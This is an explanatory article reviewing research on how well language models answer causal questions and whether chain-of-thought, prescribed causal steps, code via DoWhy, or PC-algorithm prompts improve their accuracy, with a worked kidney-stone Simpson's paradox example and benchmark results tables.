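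Reasoning models did better in mathematics partly because they recovered from mistakes more often. When a response to a MATH-500 problem contained a detectable failure, they still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, against 17.8% for the comparison models. On LogiQA2, reasoning models recovered 11.1% of the time and the comparison models 24.5%. The comparison models also skipped steps more often on LogiQA2 and scored higher, which Nyandwi and colleagues attribute to questions where quickly recognizing an argument's form helps.

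Expressed doubt was a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Reasoning models expressed doubt several times as often as the comparison models, yet text responses that expressed doubt were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those that didn't. Harder questions probably produce more doubt, and when Nyandwi and colleagues compared several responses to the same mathematics question, expressed doubt had almost no relation to whether a reasoning model was right. Confidence that matched the strength of the argument was a much better predictor of a right answer, but GPT-4o could see the correct answers when it labelled the responses, which may have exaggerated that link.

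The models in that table are small, and there is less evidence on the strongest models. *BrainBench* (2026) tested frontier models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, on commonsense questions. Extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason before it answers, helped models work out what a speaker meant when the literal reading was wrong, but it hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. The paper attributes the harm to further reasoning that sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer.

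*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models failed more often on questions about what people believe or intend when their reasoning was longer. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that length caused some of them and that the correlation doesn't only reflect hard questions producing longer reasoning. The models also tended to start from the answer options and then produce a justification for one. Making them reach a conclusion before matching it to an option reduced their errors.

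### The cost in time and tokens

In the Wharton test, the step-by-step instruction increased response times by 35% to 600% (5 to 15 seconds) for ordinary models and by 20% to 80% (10 to 20 seconds) for reasoning models, which were already slow. Meincke and colleagues judged that gains of about 3% rarely justified the extra time.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey, reports that models trained to reason can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain. It also reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. A literature review in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens in models that kept abandoning one line of reasoning for another. A longer wait therefore does not indicate a better answer.

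### Calculations and judgements in causal questions

Some causal questions require a calculation, such as how often a shop's site would fail if its engineers installed an update every day, assuming sales are the only confounder. Others require a search through a graph, such as whether a fault in one part of a system can reach another. Based on the results from Sprague and colleagues, written steps should help considerably with both kinds of question, at least in a model that would otherwise answer directly. Having the model write code for the calculation should help even more.

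Other causal questions depend on deciding what to calculate. The engineer who pastes in her logs has not told the model that sales matter. If the model leaves sales out of its plan, it can do the arithmetic perfectly and still blame the update, because the site fails far more often on days with one. Calculating more accurately does not fix a plan that omits a confounder, and no formal procedure identifies which omitted factors the model should consider. For judgements of this kind, the small gains on commonsense and soft reasoning are the better guide to how much step-by-step prompting will help.

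Many questions about why something happened require both applying a formal rule and judging the evidence. The closest case in the data from Sprague and colleagues is a set of murder mysteries in which the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. The model has to judge from the story whether each suspect meets that rule. Writing out the steps produced moderate gains on these mysteries, and a diagnosis that applies known rules to untidy evidence might show similar gains.

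The experiment with the vehicles suggests a risk for causal explanations. If most of the site's past failures followed an update, a chain that begins by stating this pattern could lead the model to overlook a log entry showing that today's failure was different. The experiment used an artificial task and models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether current models do this with real logs.

Reasoning can also interfere with gathering evidence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures in a system where one model decides when to search for information or run code. In some cases, reasoning led the model to do a calculation itself instead of running code, to word a search so that it could only confirm an existing guess, or to conclude that a document was unavailable without trying to open it. The same system handled these cases better without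 explicit thinking. These are selected examples and don't show how often such failures occur, but a model investigating a server failure could make the same mistakes.

Most of these tests also used multiple-choice or short answers, whereas the engineers want a written explanation. Sprague and colleagues included one free-response dataset, BiGGen Bench, and had each model plan its response before writing it. A second model then graded the response without seeing the plan. The share of responses graded 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 79.3% to 91.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 77.7% to 70.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and the overall improvement was mild. A gain on multiple-choice questions about causes may therefore shrink when the model must write the explanation itself.

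## Prompts that prescribe the steps of a causal analysis

An instruction to think step by step lets the model choose the steps. Researchers have also written prompts that list the steps for answering causal questions. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published an early one, CausalCoT (causal chain of thought), along with CLadder, a set of yes-or-no causal questions to test it on. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) retested CausalCoT on a newer model and compared it with several alternatives.

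CausalCoT has six steps. The model extracts a causal graph from the question, names the type of query, writes the query in formal notation, collects the relevant data, derives a formula that it can evaluate with those data, and calculates the answer. A statistician trained in Pearl's methods would work in much the same way.

### The six steps applied to kidney stones

A 1986 study of kidney stone removal compared open surgery (treatment A) with percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), a newer and less invasive procedure. Glymour (2026) uses the results in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* to teach medical librarians about confounders.

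| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 cleared (93.1%) | 234 of 270 cleared (86.7%) |
| Large (2 cm or more) | 192 of 263 cleared (73.0%) | 55 of 80 cleared (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 cleared (78.0%) | 289 of 350 cleared (82.6%) |

Treatment A had a higher success rate than treatment B for both small and large kidney stones, yet B had a higher success rate overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital might give a model these figures and ask which treatment is more likely to succeed.

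In step one, the model draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Stone size affects success, because large stones are harder to clear. It also affects the choice of treatment, because doctors tended to use the newer procedure on small stones. Treatment affects success too, so the graph has three arrows: size → treatment, size → success and treatment → success.

In step two, the model names the type of query. The hospital wants to know how much the success rate would change if every patient received A rather than B, which is an average treatment effect. Other types include the probability of an outcome among cases where something else is observed, and the part of an effect that passes through a particular link.

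Step three puts the query into notation. With Y for success, it is P(Y | do(A)) − P(Y | do(B)).

In step four, the model collects the four success rates for small and large stones and the share of patients with each size. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones.

Step five is the hardest to follow. The expression from step three describes what would happen if someone assigned the treatments, but the hospital only has records of what doctors chose. The model therefore has to find a formula that uses ordinary probabilities and gives the same result. A rule called the backdoor criterion tells it which factors to hold fixed. A backdoor path connects treatment to outcome but begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, and the only one here is treatment ← size → success. Holding size fixed blocks that path, and the treatment does not change the size, so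 the adjustment formula from the website example applies. For treatment A it becomes:

P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y | A, small) P(small) + P(Y | A, large) P(large)

Step six is arithmetic:

- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3%
- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9%

When the comparison is adjusted for stone size, treatment A is ahead by about 5 points. The raw totals compare different groups, since 75% of the patients who got A had large stones, compared with 23% of those who got B. The adjustment formula gives both treatments the same mix of patients. Lu (2023), in *Causal Confirmation Measures*, describes this as imagining that each patient's stone stays the same size whichever treatment the patient gets.

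As with the website, the answer is right only if there is no other confounder, such as frailer patients being more likely to get one of the treatments.

### What happens when the graph is wrong

Suppose the model instead draws an arrow from treatment to size, perhaps because it assumes doctors measured the stones after treatment had begun to break them up. Size is then a mediator, a factor through which the treatment has some of its effect. No arrow points into the treatment, so there is no backdoor path to block, and the formula in step five reduces to each treatment's raw success rate. The model subtracts 82.6% from 78.0%, gets −4.6 points and recommends treatment B.

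Every later step follows correctly from the first. The query type and notation are the same as before, the data are accurate, and the subtraction is right, so someone who checked only the calculation would find no error. A model that left stone size out of its graph would reach the same answer by the same arithmetic.

The model also can't avoid the mistake by always adjusting for every variable it has data on. Lu describes a drug for high blood pressure that has a side effect, which slightly lowers the recovery rate both among patients with high pressure and among those with low pressure. The drug still raises the overall recovery rate, because it moves patients from the first group to the second. The raw rates are right, and adjusting for blood pressure would hide the benefit. Glymour gives a similar example in which exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by reducing cholesterol,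 so a study that adjusts for cholesterol understates the benefit of exercise.

The counts alone are not enough to tell whether stone size is a confounder or a mediator. Choosing the right graph requires knowing that doctors measured the stones before they chose a treatment. If the model writes the graph down, a doctor can at least see an arrow from treatment to size and object to it.

### Thirteen models on CLadder

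CLadder questions give probabilities and require a yes-or-no answer, and causal inference software computes the correct answers. Shrestha and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them, about 40% on association, 20% on intervention and 40% on counterfactuals. One association question asks whether an alarm is more likely to ring when the husband set it. One intervention question asks whether a manager's signature on a termination letter makes it less likely that the employee will be fired.

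One of the counterfactual questions is whether the speaker's decision to take the stairs or the elevator affects penguins' survival by changing their mood. To answer, the model has to consider what would happen if the speaker took the stairs but the penguins were in the mood that taking the elevator would have caused, a combination that no experiment can produce.

To test whether models were relying on familiar facts, the experimenters used GPT-4o to write two altered versions of each question, which they checked by hand. A question about smoking mothers and infant mortality became one about smoking mothers and ice cream sales, and then one about "lkjh" and "cdre", with the same probabilities throughout. The experimenters also found no sign that the models had memorised the original questions.

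The table shows each model's accuracy when it received only the question and an instruction to end with yes or no. The first three columns of figures cover the questions with familiar content, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All familiar | All unusual | All nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
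| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.3% | 72.6% | 55.0% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 79.7% | 54.3% | 64.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.9% | 87.3% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| WizardLM 2 8x22B | 88.4% | 82.7% | 68.1% | 79.2% | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.2% | 87.8% | 69.1% | 79.7% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.1% | 85.3% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
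| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 91.4% | 90.9% | 70.1% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 90.9% | 70.1% | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 85.8% | 76.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% | 82.8% |
| o3-mini | 96.8% | 88.3% | 74.6% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 86.9% |

Counterfactual questions were the hardest for all but two of the models. Replacing familiar content with nonsense mattered much less. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11 points, but most of the larger models lost 5 or fewer, and o3-mini lost none. The larger models were evidently doing more than repeating facts about smoking.

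DeepSeek R1, built from the same base model as V3, scored 89.1% on the familiar questions with no special prompt. The two models scored nearly the same on association and intervention, but R1 was 18.6 points ahead on counterfactuals, where V3 was weakest.

The experimenters also sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers by their main error. The model had misread the causal relationships in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, relied on intuition instead of calculating in 23, and taken the wrong figures from the question in 8. Most of these are mistakes in deciding what to calculate, so one might expect a prompt that prescribes the steps to prevent them.

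A model can answer correctly here despite a faulty derivation, as Wei and colleagues warned about yes-or-no questions. In the question about the manager, a signature raises the chance of being fired by 38 percentage points under one decision by the chief executive and by 35 under the other. Because both effects are increases, a model that weights the two cases wrongly can still reach the correct answer, which is no.

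The paper's own solution to the penguin question has a mistake of this kind. Its listed formula and probabilities give 0.28 × (0.78 − 0.43) + 0.60 × (0.22 − 0.57), or −0.112. The printed calculation uses a different expression and gives 0.0173, which has the opposite sign, but the solution still ends with the dataset's official answer.

### CausalCoT against other prompts

Shrestha and colleagues cite Jin's 2023 result that CausalCoT raised GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder from 62.03% to 70.40%. They then tested CausalCoT and six other prompting methods on GPT-4o. In the table below, the second column covers all three versions of the questions, and the others cover only the familiar version.

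| Prompt given to GPT-4o | All versions | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 82.0% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 70.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 83.2% | 95.6% | 92.9% | 71.1% |
| CausalCoT | 79.6% | 93.1% | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| CausalCoT, majority of 3 | 82.2% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 68.6% |
| CausalCoT, majority of 5 | 81.6% | 94.1% | 87.8% | 68.6% |
| CausalCoT, majority of 10 | 82.0% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 69.6% |
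| CausalToT (branching) | 86.4% | 96.3% | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| CausalPoT (code) | 90.8% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 92.5% |

With GPT-4o, CausalCoT's six prescribed steps lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while the ordinary step-by-step instruction raised it by 1.2. These differences are small, since chance alone can move a score by about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 80%. But CausalCoT scored below the question alone in eight of the nine combinations of content and level, so it is unlikely to have helped.

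Taking the majority answer from several CausalCoT runs brought the score back to about where it had been without any prompt, and ten runs did no better than three.

As in the Wharton test, the prompt with the question alone did not forbid written steps, and GPT-4o often calculated without being asked to. This may be why CausalCoT stopped helping. GPT-4 in 2023 may have been helped by a plan, whereas GPT-4o had to replace its own steps with a plan that required it to classify the query first.

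The model most often went wrong in that classification. In 50 of the CausalCoT failures, the first error came in step one 3 times, step two 18 times, step three 17 times and step four 12 times. In the kidney-stone example the greatest danger is in step one, but CLadder questions give the model a strong hint about the graph. The question about the manager already splits its figures by the chief executive's decision, which is the factor to adjust for, whereas hospital records and server logs are rarely split by the confounder in advance.

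CausalToT, the branching version, follows the same six steps but has the model write three candidates for each of steps one, two, three and five. The model scores the candidates from 1 to 10 and keeps the best. This method scored 4.4 points higher than prompting with the question alone, but it required many more calls to the model. Choosing the query type remained the weak point, accounting for 23 of 50 failures. The method never returns to an earlier step, so a bad candidate that the model scores highly affects every later step.

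### Handing the calculation to code

In CausalPoT, the model writes a short program instead of a chain of thought. The program creates artificial data that match the probabilities in the question, specifies the causal graph and estimates the effect with DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the model uses the estimate to answer yes or no.

This was the only prompt that made counterfactual questions about as easy as the others. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 70.1% to 92.5%, more than 10 points above DeepSeek R1's. Across all versions of the questions, GPT-4o with code beat R1 by 2.7 points and o3-mini by 4.0.

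Better arithmetic alone cannot explain the gain. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier test on 100 CLadder questions in which a model scored 76% when it used Python only as a calculator and 75% with CausalCoT. DoWhy can also do step five, since it can derive the right formula from a graph. However, the code prompt also included three worked examples, one from each level of Pearl's hierarchy, and a warning not to confuse the probability of X given Y with the probability of both X and Y. These additions may explain some of the improvement.

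On association questions, the code did slightly worse than the question alone. The artificial data may be part of the reason, because the paper's illustration uses 1,000 simulated cases, few enough that a small difference could have the wrong sign by chance.

A model that writes code must still choose a graph and a query. The most common failure was calling the wrong library function, often because the model had misjudged which kind of causal question it was answering. Incorrect graphs were less common.

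### Deriving the graph from correlations

CausalCoT prompts the model to extract a graph but gives it no procedure for finding one. *C²P* (Bagheri, Alinejad and colleagues, 2024) provides a procedure, the Causal Chain of Prompting, which divides the work into five subtasks and nine prompts. It borrows from the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from patterns of correlation.

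One test question describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The task is to decide whether A directly affects C.

The model first lists the variables and the stated relations. It then builds a table in which any variable might cause any other, and removes the link between A and B because they are independent. That leaves A and B each linked to C. If C caused both of them, or if one influenced the other through C, A and B would normally be correlated. They aren't, so A and B must both cause C, and the answer is yes.

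Bagheri and colleagues tested the method on 120 such questions, each with three to six variables. The correct answer was yes for half of them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 54.2% when told to think step by step and 91.7% with the nine prompts. Llama 3.1 70B went from 48.1% to 81.7%. The gains in the abstract are smaller, apparently because they are measured against the best plain score in the same family of models. When the experimenters instead put ten worked examples into a single prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.3%. On 30 short stories that GPT-4 had written around similar patterns, it gave 27 right answers with the nine prompts and 14 without them.

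The plain chains of thought also broke the problem into parts, sometimes more than nine. According to Bagheri and colleagues, the models failed because they chose the wrong parts. Prescribed steps helped much more here than they helped GPT-4o on CLadder. This may be because many CLadder questions can be answered with a familiar calculation using percentages, whereas a model that doesn't think of the PC algorithm is unlikely to reproduce it by accident.

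The method became less reliable as the graphs grew. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes in the first three subtasks, but its accuracy on the final answer fell from 98.7% with three variables to 84.1% with four, 75% with five and 70% with six. Most of the errors began in the fourth subtask, where the model removes links and works out the directions of arrows. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main result of 91.7%, because the average would be about 82% if each graph size had the same number of questions.

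Even when executed perfectly, the procedure leaves some links without a direction if several graphs can produce the same pattern of correlations. For instance, a correlation between A and B cannot by itself show which one is the cause. Bagheri and colleagues consider it an advantage that the finished table shows which questions the data cannot answer. The procedure also assumes that the list of variables is complete.

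### Checking each link in a chain

Many causal questions come with no data at all, only a possible cause and an effect. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, address questions of this kind, such as whether a change in one thing makes another more or less likely. Their method has four stages:

1. The model identifies the cause, the outcome and any negation in the wording.
2. Starting from the cause, it proposes effects, then effects of those effects, up to four steps away. At each step it keeps the two that seem most likely to lead to the outcome.
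3. It gives each link in the resulting chains a confidence between 0 and 1, by considering whether changing the first item would change the second. The score of a chain is the product of these numbers, and the method drops chains below 0.6.
4. It combines the remaining chains. Each link either increases or decreases the next item, and multiplying the signs gives the direction of the whole chain. If the chains clearly favour one direction, that is the answer. Otherwise the model sees the chains and decides.

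Stage three multiplies the confidences of the links, which lowers the scores of long chains. A chain of two links with a confidence of 0.9 each scores 0.81, but a chain of five such links scores 0.59, and the method discards it.

Lan and colleagues tested three small models on medical questions, questions about everyday processes and questions built from causal claims on the web.

| Questions | Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Causal-Audit |
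|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (200) | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 40.0% | 74.5% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 42.5% | 52.5% | 81.5% |
| Processes (212) | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| | Mistral 7B | 31.1% | 37.7% | 65.1% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 44.3% | 54.7% | 60.4% |
| Web claims (100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 72.0% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
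| | Ministral 3 8B | 66.0% | 69.0% | 79.0% |

Causal-Audit scored highest in every row, while an ordinary chain of thought of up to four sentences did worse than direct answering in three of the nine. The size of the gains is less certain. The scores come from the paper's "best-of-multiple-attempts setting", which could inflate them. Some of the baselines are also suspiciously low. Mistral 7B answered only 31.1% of the two-option process questions correctly, so reversing all its answers would have scored 68.9%, more than Causal-Audit did. A model that is wrong this often may be misreading the wording, and Causal-Audit's first stage might help simply by separating "more" from "less".

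A further problem is that Lan and colleagues took the correct answers to the medical questions from patient records, by comparing how common a disease was among patients with and without a symptom. They acknowledge that this measures association, which is only a proxy for the effect of an intervention. Applied to the kidney-stone records, the same method would label treatment B the better one.

The main example given for Causal-Audit shows how the audit can fail. The question was whether Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, becomes more or less likely if a patient has not noticed fatigue, aches or a change in well-being. An ordinary chain of thought led to the answer "more", on the grounds that the early disease may cause no symptoms. Causal-Audit produced the correct answer, "less", based on three chains. In the first, having no symptoms lowers the patient's overall health, and better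 health makes Chagas disease more likely. In the second, having no symptoms increases the risk factors for the disease, which make it more likely. The third begins the same way but adds that a higher probability of infection makes Chagas disease less likely.

Most of these links are false, and some are close to the reverse of the truth, yet the model gave the links it kept confidences of about 0.9 to 1.0. The same model proposed and judged the links, and here its judging did not help. The method still reached the correct answer because two of the three chains happened to point towards "less". A doctor could quickly reject the chains because they are explicit, but their scores would not have helped her see that they were wrong.

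Causal-Audit also looks only for effects of the supposed cause. Stone size is a cause of the treatment, so it would never enter a graph built forward from the treatment. This limitation matters less when the model answers from general knowledge about how things work, but it makes the method unsuitable for interpreting records like the hospital's.

### Whether reasoning models still need prescribed steps

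The direct test is to ask the same reasoning model the same causal questions with and without a list of steps. None of these three studies did this. Shrestha and colleagues tried their prompts only on GPT-4o, Bagheri and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, and Lan and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The indirect evidence is against CausalCoT. It raised GPT-4's score by about 8 points but slightly lowered GPT-4o's, and reasoning models given no special prompt outperformed GPT-4o. Training a model to reason seems to provide much of the planning that the six steps once did. A list of steps might even interfere with that planning, since experiments by Nyandwi and colleagues showed that instructions about how to reason can raise or lower a reasoning model's accuracy.

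The case for prescribing a procedure is stronger when the model would not otherwise use it. This was true of GPT-4 Turbo on the correlation puzzles, although a current reasoning model may well use the PC algorithm unprompted. A prompt could also tell the model to write code. In early 2025, R1 still missed about 18% of the familiar counterfactual questions, while the weaker GPT-4o missed 7.5% when it could call a causal library. Stronger models have since left less room for improvement, but a library applies the same rules every time, and anyone can rerun the program.

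Asking for the graph can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the score. In the kidney-stone case, a hospital that sees only "treatment B, by 4.6 points" has little to question. If the prompt also requires a list of arrows, a doctor who knows when the stones were measured can find the mistake without redoing the mathematics. This helps only if the model's answer follows from the graph it wrote.

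## Accuracy on causal questions and on the causes of real failures

The prompts in the previous section suit questions that can be answered with a formula, but everyday questions about cause and blame often can't be. In October 2022, Suzgun and colleagues tested such everyday questions as part of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater.

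The causal judgement task has 187 short stories, each followed by a yes-or-no question about causation or intention. In one story, a man tries to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips, and the bullet hits the neighbour only after bouncing off a boulder. The question is whether the man shot him intentionally. The expected answer is no, because the answer key follows what most people say about such cases.

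| Model | Direct answering | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| PaLM 540B | 61.0% | 59.4% |
| InstructGPT | 57.8% | 56.1% |

Human raters averaged 69.6%. All three models, which date from 2022, scored lower with written steps, although PaLM and InstructGPT each got only about three fewer questions right. Codex got about 18 fewer right, even though the same kind of prompt raised its average over all 23 tasks from 56.6% to 73.9%. A chain of thought can't calculate how most people would assign blame, so the result fits the small gains on commonsense and soft reasoning described earlier.

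### Inferring causes from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built Corr2Cause, a test of models' ability to determine whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. The questions have the same form as the closed-system puzzles in the previous section, and their answers don't depend on opinion. The variables are letters, so a model can't use facts about smoking or the weather to answer.

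To write the questions, Jin and colleagues generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables and worked out the correlations each one implies. They then grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations. A claim counts as valid only if it holds for every graph in the group, so a correlation between A and B alone does not make "A directly causes B" valid.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a model that always answers no is right 84.8% of the time. Researchers therefore mainly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of valid claims to which it answers yes).

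F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an F1 of only 29.1 out of 100 when it answered directly. Always answering yes gives 26.4, and always answering no gives 0. GPT-4 rejected every valid claim that one variable directly caused another. It accepted every valid claim about a common cause, but about 88% of its yes answers to such claims were wrong.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a fuller prompt that called it an expert in causal inference, included two examples and ended with "Let's think step by step." The F1 score rose from 21.7 to 25.4, but accuracy fell from 69.5% to 52.0%. Judging by the published figures, the model answered yes to about 42% of the questions instead of 24%, and its precision hardly changed. Always answering yes would still have given a higher F1 score.

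Later studies got much better results by having the model work through an intermediate graph. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, 2024) split the PC algorithm into eight questions, gave worked examples for each, and passed the answers from one question to the next. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (*Structured Thinking Matters*, 2025) had Qwen3-32B write the stated correlations as a graph in a fixed format before it judged the claim. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (*Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, 2025) gave reasoning models a description of the PC algorithm, either in one prompt or split across four, with a program passing the results from one prompt to the next.

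| Model | Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct answering | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| PaLM 2 | Worked examples with steps | 30 | Not stated |
| PaLM 2 | Eight questions | 64 | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Direct answering | 32.7 | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Graph first | 48.3 | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | One prompt | 64.6 | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Four prompts | 79.8 | 93.3% |
| o3-mini | One prompt | 66.3 | 90.1% |
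| o3-mini | Four prompts | 83.8 | 95.3% |

Qwen3's F1 score was higher when it drew the graph, but it also accepted more invalid claims. Out of every 1,000 questions, about 155 contain a valid claim. The figures from Sun and colleagues imply that the model found about 53 of these when it answered directly and 102 when it drew the graph. The number of invalid claims it accepted also rose, from about 114 to 164, although Sun and colleagues describe the method as reducing false positives. An engineer using such a model would be told more of the real causes, but also more false ones.

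The four-prompt method had no such drawback for o3-mini, whose precision rose from 70.2% to 90.9% and recall from 62.8% to 77.8%. But Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar described the algorithm even in the single prompt, so their comparison doesn't show how well either reasoning model does when given only the question. The gap between GPT-4 and o3-mini therefore reflects both the models' training and the instructions.

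Even with the eight questions, PaLM 2 was less accurate on systems with five or six variables than on those with up to four, where it was nearly always right. Its accuracy on the smaller systems probably overstates its skill, because the correct answer to every test question with two or four variables was "no".

### The causal parrots argument

In 2023, GPT-4 could explain many ordinary events correctly but did little better than random guessing on the Corr2Cause benchmark. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models answer causal questions by repeating causal facts from their training text.

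A scientist could infer from measurements and some assumptions that altitude affects air temperature, but a language model can pick this up from an encyclopedia article. The model will also learn false causal claims this way, which would explain why only some of its answers are right.

A theorem about Pearl's causal hierarchy shows that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one. Text is observed data, but it can still answer questions about interventions because it can state what causes what. For example, countries that eat more chocolate tend to have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth is a plausible common cause, but figures on chocolate and prizes alone can't confirm this. If a text states that wealth causes both and that chocolate has no effect on prizes, a reader can predict that eating more chocolate wouldn't win a country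 more prizes.

Zečević and colleagues express this with structural causal models, sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. They call one model "meta" to another if data observed from the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. Proving this would require tracing the facts to the training data and showing that they were the best answers for the training objective. They consider both steps infeasible or nearly so, and tested only how often models answer correctly.

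One experiment used 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Worked examples with written steps raised GPT-3's score from 45% to 100%, that of Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, from 50% to 75%, and that of Meta's OPT from 20% to 80%. The higher scores are for whichever number of examples worked best.

Zečević and colleagues give two reasons to discount the gains. First, always answering yes would score 75%, and with some sets of examples Luminous and OPT did give the same answer to every question. This can't explain GPT-3's perfect score. Second, the examples demonstrate how to solve the problem, so a model can copy the procedure without understanding it. This might explain GPT-3's score, but Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that children also learn to solve some maths problems by following steps mechanically.

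The conjecture is hardest to defend for questions that involve no familiar facts. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", when given worked examples. DeepSeek R1 scored about 87% on the nonsense versions of CLadder questions in tests by Shrestha and colleagues, and o3-mini reached an F1 of 83.8 on Corr2Cause, where the variables are only letters. Corr2Cause itself has been public since 2023, and the models may have learned the procedures from their training text, but applying a known procedure to new premises is different from repeating a causal fact.

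Other models relied on familiar wording. Jin and colleagues trained a small model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, on Corr2Cause until it reached an F1 of 94.7 on the test questions. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the causal claims and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet of variable names, so that A became Z. By contrast, PaLM 2 with the eight questions did equally well when Sgouritsa and colleagues changed the letters in its instructions and examples, and only slightly worse when they changed the wording.

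When a question is about ordinary events, a model can often recall a suitable cause and has less need to work one out. The success of some models on puzzles about letters therefore doesn't show how they answer such questions.

### Questions about recent news

One way to limit recall is to ask about events after the model's training data ends. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in CausalProbe-2024, a set of multiple-choice questions based on news published after 1 January 2024. Each question includes a background passage and asks for a cause or an effect. The training data of the four models tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

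All four models scored much lower on these questions than on older benchmarks such as COPA, whose text dates from before 2011. On the harder version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% and Llama 2 7B got about half right. Since news articles mostly use ordinary words and ideas, Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to how recent the text is. They conclude that these models retrieve causal knowledge but can't deduce new causal knowledge.

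However, the newer questions also differ from the older ones in format and possibly in difficulty, which confounds the comparison. They include background passages, and the harder version tests whether models can reject misleading causal relationships. A better test would use the same method to write questions from news published before and after each model's training data ends. A drop in accuracy only on the later news would be much stronger evidence of recall.

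Chi and colleagues also argue that predicting text one token at a time makes it hard for models to learn causal relations from unfamiliar text, because a sentence can mention an effect before its cause, as in "the school closed because of the rain". But this order need not limit the relations a model can represent. Once the model has read the whole sentence, both events are in its context, and the word "because" indicates which came first.

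The experiments cover only single pairs of cause and effect, not chains with intermediate events. The four models also predate reasoning models, so the results don't show whether long written reasoning would help with unfamiliar news.

### CausalFlip and training on explicit steps

CausalFlip, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, penalises models that answer by matching a question to a similar one they have seen. The two questions in each pair concern the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The second is whether the monsoon season will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes.

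Wang and colleagues put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that learns to associate umbrellas, traffic and monsoons with "no" will therefore get the test question wrong.

From such pairs alone, a model could learn that the answer to the first type of question is always no. Wang and colleagues prevent this by including an equal number of pairs with the answers reversed. For example, typing practice improves typing speed during a city's budget week, but the budget week affects neither practice nor speed. They also phrase half of the pairs as statements to judge rather than direct questions.

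These pairs come from the part of the benchmark on confounders. Two other parts cover chains, in which one event causes a second, which causes a third, and colliders, in which two events each cause a third.

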